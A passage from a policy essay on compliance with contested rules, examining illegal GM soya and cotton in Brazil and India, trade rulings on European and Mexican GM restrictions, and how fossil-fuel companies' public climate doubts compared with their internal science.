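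The ecological case for caution has held up better. The National Academies called the evolution of resistant weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. If farmers spray the same weedkiller every year, the few weeds that survive it multiply. In *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide-tolerant cotton* (2021), Keshav Kranthi of the International Cotton Advisory Committee warns of such "superweeds", and adds that Indian farms are too small to keep the cotton's pollen out of neighbouring fields. Scientists also disagree about whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while American and European regulators have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer.

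Some objections to genetically modified crops are economic. According to an activist's figures cited in Roy (2013), *Toward Genetic Democracy*, the ten largest seed companies had 37% of the world's commercial seed market in 1995 and 73% in 2009. A feeding trial does not address a farmer's fear of depending on those companies.

### Brazil's smuggled soya

Brazil's biosafety commission, CTNBio, approved Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant Roundup Ready soya in September 1998. A consumer group called IDEC argued in court that the law required an environmental impact assessment first, and by December the courts had blocked commercial planting (Franke, Greco and colleagues, *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy in Brazil*, 2009). The court relied on the precautionary principle, which it found in Brazil's constitution. Bauer (2006), in *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*, quotes the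 federal judge as fearing "a civilisation bearing alien creatures". Such language is unlikely to have persuaded farmers who already thought the ban unscientific.

Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, shares a 500-kilometre border with Argentina, where farmers could legally plant Roundup Ready soya from 1996. Smugglers brought the seed across the border. In late 1998 the Workers' Party won the state election and declared Rio Grande do Sul a GM-free zone. The next year its officials tested 700 silos, confiscated 3,588 sacks of soya (about 215 tonnes) and referred 24 producers to the federal police. Farmers' organisations set up roadblocks and refused to cooperate.

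That November the vice-governor offered a compromise: the state would suspend enforcement for three weeks while farmers replaced GM seed with conventional seed, and the state bank would pay. Processing companies supported the idea, but the main farmers' federation walked out. In December the state legislature blocked enforcement altogether, on the grounds that GM crops were a federal matter.

Nobody kept official statistics on an illegal crop, so the estimates depended on who made them.

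| Date | Area | Estimated GM share of soya | Who made the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1998 | Rio Grande do Sul | 15% | Outgoing state agriculture secretary |
| September 1999 | Rio Grande do Sul | 30% | Main seed producer |
| November 1999 | Rio Grande do Sul | 4% | New state agriculture secretary |
| 2001 | Brazil | 30% | US Department of Agriculture |
| March 2003 | Brazil | 12% | Brazilian agriculture ministry |

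The March 2003 figure, from Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003), amounts to about 6 million tonnes out of 49 million, most of it in Rio Grande do Sul. Bauer puts the GM share of that state's soya at 80% by 2004, and other estimates range from 70% to 90%. On any of these estimates, the state ended up with the most GM soya in the country, although its government was the only one that had run a campaign to enforce the ban in 1999.

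By then President Lula's government could either destroy the crop, which could have brought large compensation claims, or let farmers sell it. It let them sell the 2003 harvest, although the environment minister, Marina Silva, objected that the crop was illegal. In September the government issued a decree allowing planting for one more year. Another temporary measure followed, and in March 2005 a new biosafety law settled who could approve GM crops.

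### India's cotton

In 2001 bollworms, a kind of caterpillar, devastated the cotton in the Indian state of Gujarat, except for a variety called Navbharat 151. The environment ministry had a packet of the seed tested and found a Bt gene in it. The seed company had been selling Navbharat 151 as an ordinary hybrid, without approval, and many farmers may therefore not have known they were breaking a rule.

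On 18 October the national approval committee ordered Gujarat to uproot and burn the crop and to work out compensation. State officials replied that farmers had planted nearly 11,000 acres and already picked the cotton twice. On 31 October, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001), the committee instead told the state to buy the remaining cotton at the official support price, destroy the seeds, store the fibre and clear the fields after the last picking.

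Earlier that year the committee had refused to approve Bt cotton from Mahyco, Monsanto's Indian partner, and had asked for more field trials. It approved Mahyco's cotton in spring 2002. Roy credits the decision largely to the argument that the government had no right to deny farmers a technology they wanted so much. Opponents of GM crops found this hard to answer because they claimed to speak for farmers. But Mahyco's new trials were already under way when the ministry found the illegal cotton, so the approval might have come soon anyway.

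Navbharat 151 itself remained illegal. Farmers crossed it with local cotton to make new varieties, which they called "loose seeds". In 2012, ten years after farmers could first buy Bt cotton legally, illegal seed still made up an estimated 25% to 30% of Gujarat's Bt seed market. Roy suggests the illegal seed may have suited local conditions better than the approved seed.

#### Herbicide-tolerant cotton

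India has never approved herbicide-tolerant cotton, but a government committee estimated that it covered 15% of the cotton area in four states in 2017, according to BQ Prime's *Despite Knocks And Shocks, Mahyco Reapplies 'In Good Faith'*. In 2021 N. P. Patel of the National Seed Association of India estimated that illegal sales had risen from 3 million packets to at least 7.5 million in a year. In October 2026 a new study estimated illegal sales at 12.5 million packets, planted on 24% to 30% of India's cotton area, according to Business Standard's *Govt should allow HTBt cotton cultivation; farmers need tech* (2026).

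The later figures come from a 2026 study supported by two seed industry associations, which want the government to approve the crop so that their members can sell it. *25% of cotton acres in India now grows illegal seed* (Jha, 2026) reports that the industry's sales of approved seed fell by 22.3% between 2022 and 2026. The study also covered only 16 districts. Still, its researchers tested plants from the fields as well as interviewing farmers, and a smaller survey without industry backing also found widespread use.

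The ban was still in force in October 2026. Mahyco and Monsanto had withdrawn their first application in 2016 because of a dispute over government policy on sharing technology. Regulators asked for a fresh dossier on a later application in 2023, according to Business Standard's *Bt cotton approval delayed as regulator seeks fresh inputs from developer*. Farmers disagree about what the government should do. Some in Gujarat asked for newer GM crops in November 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Gujarat farmers seek next generation of GM crops, urge science-led policy* (2026). But in June a farmers' union had demanded that the government withdraw even Bt cotton, according to Organiser's *Bharatiya Kisan Sangh demands centre to de-notify BT Cotton* (2026).

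### Disbelief or profit

According to the 2026 study, weeding an acre of Indian cotton by hand costs ₹12,000 to ₹15,000, while using glyphosate costs ₹750 to ₹850. Illegal seed costs up to ₹1,200 more per packet than approved seed, by the prices in Down To Earth's *Silent spread*, and farmers plant slightly under two packets an acre. Even with the figures least favourable to illegal seed, a farmer saves almost ₹9,000 an acre by breaking the ban. The industry has a reason to exaggerate the cost of weeding, but if the true cost were half as much, the farmer would still save about ₹2,800 an acre.

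This saving is the cost of obeying, C in the compliance condition. If a farmer had a 1% chance of getting caught and no other reason to obey, a fine would have to exceed about ₹900,000 an acre to deter him from planting the illegal cotton. Believing that the cotton leads to resistant weeds would give him little more reason to obey, because the weeds may take years to appear and also spread to other people's fields, so he would bear only a small share of the harm.

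For the *Down To Earth* article, the economist Ambika Subash surveyed more than 80 farming households in Dhar, a district of Madhya Pradesh, in May 2025. All of them knew that the seed was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted to getting it for at least one of the previous five seasons. About 90% said they had looked for new seed because pests kept attacking the approved cotton. Some larger growers later went back to approved cotton or switched to other crops, after one illegal variety yielded and earned less. These growers seem to care more about profit than about the merits of the ban.

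#### Why some Brazilian states obeyed

Brazil is a better comparison, because soya growers in different states faced the same federal ban and could read the same science. Producers in Rio Grande do Sul feared that without GM seed they would lose out to Argentina and the United States. In Paraná, two states to the north, the head of the farmers' federation said that 70% of the soya went to Europe and Japan, which restricted GM soya. Paraná's main agribusiness groups supported the ban. Bauer reports that European buyers paid 4% to 10% more for non-GM soya and Japanese buyers 40% more. R in the compliance condition was therefore large in Paraná.

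Foreign customers seem to have restrained these farmers more effectively than the police restrained farmers in Rio Grande do Sul. In May 2004 American and Canadian farmers also put off GM wheat because they feared losing export markets, although no ban applied to them.

The comparison is imperfect because smuggled seed was easier to get near the Argentine border, and the Workers' Party government had made the ban a partisan issue in Rio Grande do Sul. Franke and colleagues also found in 2009 that farmers rarely received a premium for non-GM soya, so traders may have kept much of the extra money.

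After legalisation, GM soya's share of the national soya area rose to about 66% by 2007, so many farmers who had obeyed the ban were willing to plant it once they legally could. Some had presumably respected or feared the law, and others had been unable to get the seed. The share then stopped growing. Farmers mostly said this was because GM soya earned them too little extra, not because it was dangerous.

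Bauer concludes more broadly that Brazil benefited from its caution, because soya production more than doubled between 1996 and 2004 while most of the country stayed GM-free. But production rose mainly because farmers planted more land, and it kept rising after legalisation, reaching 60 million tonnes in 2007/08, when most of the crop was GM. Non-GM status helped to sell the soya in some markets, but Brazil evidently didn't need it to expand production.

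#### Where belief still mattered

In *Biological Dispossession*, Peschard (2009) studied small farmers in southern Brazil who resisted GM seed. Some of the people who grew GM soya also kept an organic garden to feed themselves. They may have been avoiding pesticides rather than GM food, but the gardens suggest that growing a crop commercially is poor evidence of complete confidence in it.

Disbelief probably mattered most among the people who would have had to punish the farmers. In a December 1999 poll of 418 people in and around Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul, about 70% said they wouldn't buy GM food, but only 35% thought farmers who planted GM crops should be prosecuted. Unlike Uerhavn's fishers, who risked their neighbours' gossip, growers in the Indian district of Yavatmal plant illegal cotton openly with their community's support. The 2026 study found it on 76% of farms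 or fields there.

A researcher could test whether disbelief or profit leads farmers to evade a ban by asking them before planting how dangerous they think the crop is and how much they expect to earn from it, then checking their fields for GM plants. If disbelief drives evasion, sceptics should plant GM seed even where it pays only slightly better, whereas if profit does, farmers who fear the crop should still plant it wherever it pays much better. Subash's survey covers the law and the farmers' costs but not how dangerous they think the crop is, so it supports the profit explanation without ruling out disbelief.

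### How mass breach becomes legal

Enforcement gets weaker as more people break a rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that planting a banned crop earns a farmer an extra ₹45,000 a season, the fine is ₹500,000, and the authorities can prosecute 1,000 farmers a season. Planting is then profitable only if the chance of prosecution is below 9%. The ban holds as long as fewer than about 11,000 farmers plant the crop, because each one's chance of prosecution is above 9%. Once more than that plant it, breaking the ban is profitable, so others join in and each grower's chance of prosecution falls further.

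Farmers may also expect the government to give in. If they see an even chance that it will legalise the crop before any trial, the tipping point falls to about 5,600 growers. Brazil and India both relented after large breaches, so farmers who plant illegal cotton today have some reason to expect India to relent again. Legalising a crop can therefore be the sensible response to one breach and still make the next more likely.

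The political scientist Ronald Herring calls such crops "stealth seeds". *Stealth seeds* (Herring, 2007), a study of Indian cotton and Brazilian soya, describes farmers who save, cross-breed, repackage and sell the seed without biosafety officials being able to test it or Monsanto being able to collect fees on it. Herring also argues that poor farmers did better from this trade than they would have from the alternatives, so a government would have to weigh that benefit before suppressing it. A government that banned an open-weight AI model after people had downloaded it would have much the same trouble controlling its spread.

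Monsanto later enforced a rule on the farmers who had defeated the state government. Under a 2004 agreement, Brazilian soya mills collected its fees. In 2009 farmers paid 2% of the crop if they declared GM soya at the mill, or 3% plus the cost of the test if they claimed it was conventional and then failed a quick test. Officials had tried to find GM soya across a whole state, whereas Monsanto relied on checks at the few mills where farmers had to sell it. The penalty was small, but cheating was hard to hide. The fee was also much easier to accept than a ban because farmers could keep growing the crop they wanted.

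Breaking a ban can also make the hazard worse. Farmers who plant Bt cotton are supposed to plant ordinary cotton nearby as a refuge. Insects without resistance survive there and breed with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. Roy points out that nobody checks whether growers of illegal cotton plant refuges. Allowing the crop and requiring refuges might have been safer than banning it, although officials would have had to enforce that requirement too.

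### Europe's moratorium and the trade ruling

Governments that reject another country's ban can challenge it openly. From October 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, although no law required it to stop. In 1999 several member states declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and applications then stalled. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, arguing that the EU was ignoring its own scientists, who had assessed many of the products favourably. The EU denied that a moratorium existed and said it was handling each application on its merits, with proper care for a new technology.

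In 2006, the same WTO panel that had declined to treat the precautionary principle as settled law found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on products the EU had already approved.

WTO rules let a country impose a provisional measure when there is too little scientific evidence to assess a risk, provided it looks for more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU's own scientific committees had assessed the products that the six states banned, so the panel held that there was enough evidence to assess the risks and that this exception didn't apply. The panel did not decide whether GM foods were safe, and it left the EU's approval system in place. The EU lost mainly because it had delayed decisions and because some of its members had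 imposed bans that no proper risk assessment supported.

The EU had changed its rules before the ruling. In 2003 it required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient, and in May 2004 it resumed approvals. It settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. In 2015 it let member states ban the planting of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land-use policy, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

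The member states still disagree despite more evidence. The European Commission (2026) reports that their representatives voted twice on a GM authorisation, in December 2025 and January 2026, without reaching a qualified majority for or against it. In such cases the Commission has to decide. In *Epistemic brokerage in the bio-property narrative* (2010), Herring argues that both sides of the dispute over GM crops want prosperous farmers and sustainable farming but believe different accounts of what the technology does, so the dispute is not about ultimate values. If that fully explained the disagreement, twenty years of safety assessments should have narrowed it more than they have.

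### Mexico's maize

In 2020, President López Obrador decreed that Mexico would phase out GM maize for human consumption. A second decree, in February 2023, immediately banned it in dough and tortillas and required officials to replace it gradually in other foods and animal feed. Maize originated in Mexico, which has many native varieties that GM pollen could reach. Mexicans eat far more maize than Americans do, so the government argued that safety findings from elsewhere might not protect them.

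The United States, which sells Mexico a great deal of GM maize, challenged Mexico's restrictions on the crop under the North American trade agreement, and Canada supported the challenge. In December 2024 a panel ruled for the United States because Mexico had not based the restrictions on a proper risk assessment. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were sincere and suggested that Mexico pursue them through such an assessment.

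Mexico said it disagreed but would comply, and in February 2025 it cancelled the restrictions. The following month it amended its constitution to prohibit planting GM maize, describing maize as part of the country's identity. The amendment did not restrict imports.

Mexico and the EU both gave up restrictions that a trade panel had rejected, but kept or adopted limits on planting, which affect exporters much less. They also relied less on food safety to justify these limits. People who doubt the risk may find the limits easier to tolerate, since they don't have to believe in a disputed hazard to accept a rule about national identity or land use. But research showing that the crops are safe won't get such rules repealed.

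### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing now lets breeders change a plant's own genes precisely without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. Many breeders thought this absurd, because the same changes can occur naturally or through older methods that the rules exempt.

The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on plants made with new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) describe in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. Officials will treat a plant like a conventional one once they verify that it has only a limited number of changes of a kind that conventional breeding could produce. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Parliament insisted on excluding plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides from the easier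 route, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The rules apply two years after they enter into force, so from 2028.

Supporters expect the change to bring hardier crops that need fewer pesticides, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) argues. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) say that the Parliament "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". Organic growers and small breeders worry particularly about keeping their crops separate and about patents. The EU has at least kept strict rules for herbicide tolerance, where the ecological evidence for precaution is stronger.

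### Trust after a ban fails

Brazil made GM crops much easier to approve after its ban collapsed. Under the 2005 law, other officials could no longer stop a crop on safety grounds once CTNBio had judged it safe. A 2007 law let CTNBio approve crops by a simple majority instead of two-thirds, and in 2008 the council of ministers above it decided not to review its technical findings. By October 2009, CTNBio had approved 18 GM crops or combinations of traits. The ban may have provoked some of these changes, but earlier governments had also wanted a stronger CTNBio, so Brazil might have ended up with a similar system without the ban.

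Exaggerated warnings probably hurt the ban's supporters more than the ban itself did. In November 1999 a friar who spoke for Brazil's landless movement suggested on the radio that GM plants contained genetic material from HIV. Scientists of all political affiliations objected, and he admitted he had meant to provoke debate. Newspapers and opponents also linked the Workers' Party with burning crops, although federal police had done the burning. By the 2002 election, politicians in Rio Grande do Sul were presenting themselves as either for research or for crop burning, which left little room for anyone who wanted field trials but not yet commercial planting. About 40% of respondents in the 1999 poll had favoured a similar position.

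The wider public still favoured precaution while farmers were breaking the ban. In polls that Bauer cites, support for the ban in southern Brazil rose from 58% in 1999 to 77% in 2002, though Greenpeace commissioned the later poll. In India, Roy thinks that the state's failure to control illegal cotton made citizens trust its regulators less, and that Gujarat also lost the trust of farmers who bred their own seed by trying to punish them. People who had seen officials lose control of cotton had reason to doubt that those officials could control a GM food. In 2009 the national committee recommended approving a Bt aubergine, but in February 2010 the government gave in to public opposition and imposed an indefinite moratorium.

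## Early climate rules: telling sincere doubt from organised doubt

Brazilian soya growers' views on the ban on GM seed were clear without access to their private papers, but fossil-fuel companies' views are harder to judge. In the 1990s, many of these companies told governments that climate science was too uncertain to justify limits on emissions, while some of their own scientists were telling them the warming was real. Officials had to decide how much weight to give these doubts long before the companies' internal documents became public.

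### From Rio to Kyoto

In 1992 more than 180 countries signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, but had insisted on keeping binding limits out of the text. The parties had to report their emissions, and agreed that returning to earlier levels by the end of the decade would be desirable. In 1995 they decided to negotiate firm limits for industrialised countries.

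In July 1997, before the negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The resolution asked President Clinton not to accept any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without new commitments from developing countries over the same period. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that even the ozone treaty had not held developing countries to the same timetable, so the second condition practically ruled out a deal.

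The vote is weak evidence of what senators believed, because a senator who feared climate change and one who thought it imaginary could both support the resolution. The text didn't deny the hazard, and it called an exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed".

That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed that industrialised countries would cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut. Developing countries accepted no limits. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the exemption for China and India and the cost to the economy. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

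Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2003 they were 24% above it. In December 2011 a Conservative government gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect a year later. The environment minister said that staying in would cost about C$14 billion. But Canada had already fallen far behind its target under the Liberal government that ratified the treaty, so professed belief in the hazard evidently didn't guarantee compliance.

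### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon studied climate change from the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), tested how good its forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists, and found 16 numerical projections of global temperature dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had modelled 12 of these, mostly with academics, and taken the other four from outside research.

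The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They looked at warming per decade and at warming relative to the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases. The second measure avoids penalising a sound climate model for a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the measurements included zero.

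| Result | Warming per decade | Warming relative to trapped heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate projections | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Accurate, counting each graph or table once | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average skill score, all projections | 67% | 67% |
| Average skill score, company's own models | 72% | 75% |

The accuracy rate is between 63% and 83%, depending on the method. A skill score of 100% means a perfect match, and zero means the model did no better than a forecast of no change. Eighteen academic and government models had an average skill score of 69%. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C for the independent models.

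In public, the company described the science differently. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

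The accuracy scores are weaker evidence of insincerity than they first appear, because Supran and colleagues calculated them with hindsight. A manager in 1982 couldn't know that a projection would prove accurate, and might sincerely have distrusted it. The scientists' confidence at the time matters more. Their projections had an uncertainty of about 21%, similar to that of independent researchers' projections, and none of the scientists' projections suggested that human-caused warming might not occur.

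They also predicted when people would be able to detect it. The median estimate in eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, announced that it had detected a human effect on global temperature. The company's scientists had in effect named a finding and a date in advance, much as the parties to a conditional rule would, and the finding came within the predicted range. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role. A sincere doubter should have come closer to accepting that role by then, although the executives of 2004 may never have read reports from the early 1980s.

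Other oil companies had early warnings too. Supran testified to the Senate Budget Committee that the physicist Edward Teller told the American Petroleum Institute in 1959 that burning fossil fuels could melt enough ice to submerge New York. From 1979 to 1983, the institute and several large oil companies, including Shell, Texaco and Mobil, ran a task force to follow climate research.

#### ExxonMobil's reply

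ExxonMobil says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions, and notes that its scientists published much of their work in journals. Five of the twelve documents that Supran and colleagues scored were peer-reviewed papers. Their publication is a fair answer to the charge that the company hid its research, but not to the charge that its advertisements and executives contradicted that research.

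The company also objected to an earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), which compared 187 of its communications. Most of the internal documents came from Exxon and many of the advertisements from Mobil. The two were separate companies until 1999, so a statement by Mobil before then can't show that Exxon was lying. Supran and Oreskes later analysed the two companies separately and concluded "with even greater confidence" that ExxonMobil had misled the public. The statements by Raymond and Tillerson quoted above were made after the merger, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

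ExxonMobil won a fraud case in New York in 2019, but that case concerned what it told investors about the future cost of carbon rules, not what it told the public about climate science. Its critics have interests of their own. Two of the three researchers behind the 2023 study have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil company shares, and they disclose both.

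### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies also voiced doubt through joint organisations, which makes it harder to tell what each company believed. The Global Climate Coalition began in 1989 in the offices of the National Association of Manufacturers and lasted until 2002. Its members included oil, coal, power, car and chemical companies. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) lists contesting climate science and commissioning economic studies among the coalition's main activities.

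In December 1995 the coalition's science committee drafted a primer on climate change for its members. Lenny Bernstein of Mobil was one of the main authors. The draft called the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "well established" and found that rival theories that blamed natural causes "do not offer convincing arguments" against the conventional account. The coalition never published this version. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), it was still promoting some of those theories in 1999.

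Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* explains that the primer became public because car dealers sued two states over emissions rules and the lawyers on both sides had to exchange documents. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition had ignored its own experts, but soon corrected the story. According to SEJournal, the reporter, Andrew Revkin, had compared the primer with one version of a public briefing paper and missed another, which existed in some form by 1995. That version accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about how fast and how much, but it left out the primer's criticism of the rival theories.

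The coalition's public statements about uncertainty were partly true, since scientists did disagree about the rate of warming. It misled people mainly by keeping quiet about the weakness of arguments that helped its cause. William O'Keefe, who had led the coalition, said he had no idea why anyone deleted the draft's section on those arguments. DeSmog's *When Deniers Deny Their Own* (2009) treats this as feigned ignorance. O'Keefe also said he was certain that no board member had ordered the section's suppression. The draft alone doesn't show who decided to delete the section or why.

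The coalition also did not fully disclose its lobbying, which a sincere doubter would have no need to conceal. At UN climate talks in 1996, only 28 of the 45 representatives with ties to the coalition disclosed them, according to the Climate Investigations Center. The lobbying may have influenced US policy. In 2001, a State Department official's briefing notes for a meeting with the coalition included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you," although an official thanking a lobby group may exaggerate its influence.

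The coalition's members disagreed among themselves. BP left in 1996, saying that the time to consider policy was when the possibility of a link between greenhouse gases and climate change "cannot be discounted", not when the link was proven. Eight more companies had left by 2000, including four other oil companies and two carmakers. Officials who treated the coalition's position as industry's opinion would have misjudged these companies.

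### Doubt about the science and doubt about the rule

A company can accept that burning oil warms the planet and still sincerely oppose a particular treaty. The documents show that scientists at Exxon and in the coalition expected warming. They don't show that managers expected the damage to exceed the cost of cutting emissions, or thought the Kyoto Protocol would prevent much of it. Opposing Kyoto is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but telling the public that climate models were worthless while using similar ones internally is much better evidence.

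Regulators can treat objections to a rule differently from doubts about the hazard. If a company argues that a rule costs too much or exempts its rivals, officials can check the figures, and the company's motives hardly matter. If it disputes the hazard, they can require it to hand over its own forecasts and name the finding that would change its mind. Exxon's managers, asked this in 1985, would have had to say that warming would be detectable by about 2000 or contradict their own scientists. A company with sincere doubts loses little by answering. But this requirement works only alongside the duty to investigate described earlier, since a company could otherwise avoid it by stopping its research.

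### Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of each treaty's expected costs and benefits to the country. He takes the ozone figures from the EPA and bases the climate figures on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table gives both sets in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

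| For the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if only the United States acts | 1,352 | −325 |

The Kyoto Protocol's benefits were small because, by Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate, it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required only modest cuts from the rest.

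Belief is still part of the explanation, because every estimate of benefits includes a judgement about how bad the harm will be. But these figures show how little a change of belief would have mattered. An official who largely distrusted the EPA's figures, or the White House economists' estimate, would still have found Montreal worth accepting. An official who thought Nordhaus and Boyer had underestimated the benefits of Kyoto tenfold would still have expected a loss of about $205 billion. If countries could have traded emission permits worldwide, however, the American cost would have fallen to $91 billion, and the same official would have expected a gain.

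Sunstein's best evidence is that Britain and the United States swapped sides between the CFC controls and Kyoto. Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which its companies exported, but later supported Kyoto, which required little of it because its emissions had already fallen. Russia's Kyoto target was its 1990 emissions level. Its economic collapse had already cut emissions by 30%, so it had spare permits to sell. India fits this pattern less well, because it refused limits even though Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lose about 5% of national income from warming, more than any other country or region they listed. But India was poor and had contributed little to the problem, so it could reasonably expect richer countries to act first.

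Several countries that accepted the treaty had meanwhile let their emissions grow faster than the United States had.

| Country | Position on Kyoto | Target | Change in emissions, 1990–2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Refused | −7% | +13% |
| Canada | Ratified | −6% | +24% |
| Spain | Ratified | +15% | +42% |
| United Kingdom | Ratified | −12.5% | −13% |
| Russia | Ratified | 0% | −38.5% |

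Sunstein predicted widespread non-compliance from such figures, but he was wrong, at least formally. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period had complied, although nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with permits and credits. This still supports his view of national interest, since the treaty let countries comply by buying permits and credits, and Canada, which faced one of the largest bills, left.

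#### Two replies

Daniel Magraw, who worked on these issues as a government official from 1992 to 2001, denies in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* that a cost-benefit calculation decided American policy. He argues that climate change was too uncertain for anyone to calculate the benefits meaningfully, and that Kyoto was only the first of several planned steps. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so valuing the first step alone misses its purpose. Magraw blames American policy on a Congress hostile to regulation and on a Bush administration that had ties to the oil industry and disliked international law. Bush reportedly answered "It wouldn't be cool" when one of Magraw's staff asked him why he wouldn't sign.

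Magraw's strongest example is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Senate didn't approve even though the military, industry, environmental groups and both presidents supported it. National payoffs can't explain that. But much of his list concerns the Bush administration, which took office more than three years after the Byrd-Hagel vote. Hostility to regulation doesn't easily explain why every Democrat who voted supported the resolution.

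Orszag and Dinan worked at the Congressional Budget Office when they wrote *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. They accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but their first objection is to Sunstein's remedy. He proposed bringing in developing countries through a global trading system and giving China enough permits to make joining worthwhile. The United States would then have to buy permits from China. This would raise American costs without changing how much the country suffers from warming, so by Sunstein's own reasoning the United States should refuse.

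Orszag and Dinan's second objection concerns how Nordhaus and Boyer handled catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer had asked experts how likely warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, and converted the answers into a smaller, certain loss. Orszag and Dinan think many people would pay more than that average to avoid a small chance of ruin, as they do when they insure a house. A government that thought this way might accept a treaty that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The objection applies even more strongly to AI, where the feared losses are larger and experts' probabilities vary far more. But it also makes the decision depend on belief, since a government has no reason to insure against a catastrophe it considers imaginary.

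### Complying without believing

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, applies to companies whatever their managers think about the climate. Each year a power station or factory must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, after an independent verifier has checked the figure. A company that surrenders too few pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. At a price of €80, withholding an allowance would save money on average only if the chance of detection were below 44%. Officials can see in a register who has fallen short, so detection is almost certain, and nearly all companies comply. The system works because companies can measure carbon dioxide fairly accurately from the fuel they burn.

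Texas promoted clean energy under politicians who opposed climate rules. In 1999 George W. Bush, then governor, signed a law requiring more renewable power, two years before he rejected the Kyoto Protocol as president. The next governor, Rick Perry, who dismissed climate science as a fraud, signed a law in 2005 that raised the target and included a plan for power lines to the windy west of the state. Texas passed its goal for 2025 about fifteen years early and now produces more wind power than any other state. Landowners earned rent, rural counties gained tax revenue, and federal tax credits helped to pay for the turbines. Texas also remained the largest American producer of oil and gas, which is consistent with a profit motive.

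Studies that measure belief and conduct separately find a loose connection between them. Hornsey and colleagues' 2016 review of 171 studies and 25 polls found that belief in climate change had only a small to moderate effect on people's willingness to act. *Believing in climate change, but not behaving sustainably* (Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth, 2018) followed 600 Americans for a year. The most sceptical group reported more environmentally friendly habits, such as recycling and taking public transport, than the most concerned group, but the concerned group supported government climate policies much more strongly. The habits were self-reported, and someone may recycle for reasons unrelated to the climate. Still, the study suggests that disbelief affects whether people will support a rule more than how they behave from day to day.

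### When doubters take office

If disbelief matters most in politics, rules are most at risk after elections. American climate policy has changed direction with nearly every change of party since 2001. President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Kyoto's successor, in 2020. President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention, which no earlier Republican president had left, probably because it required so little.

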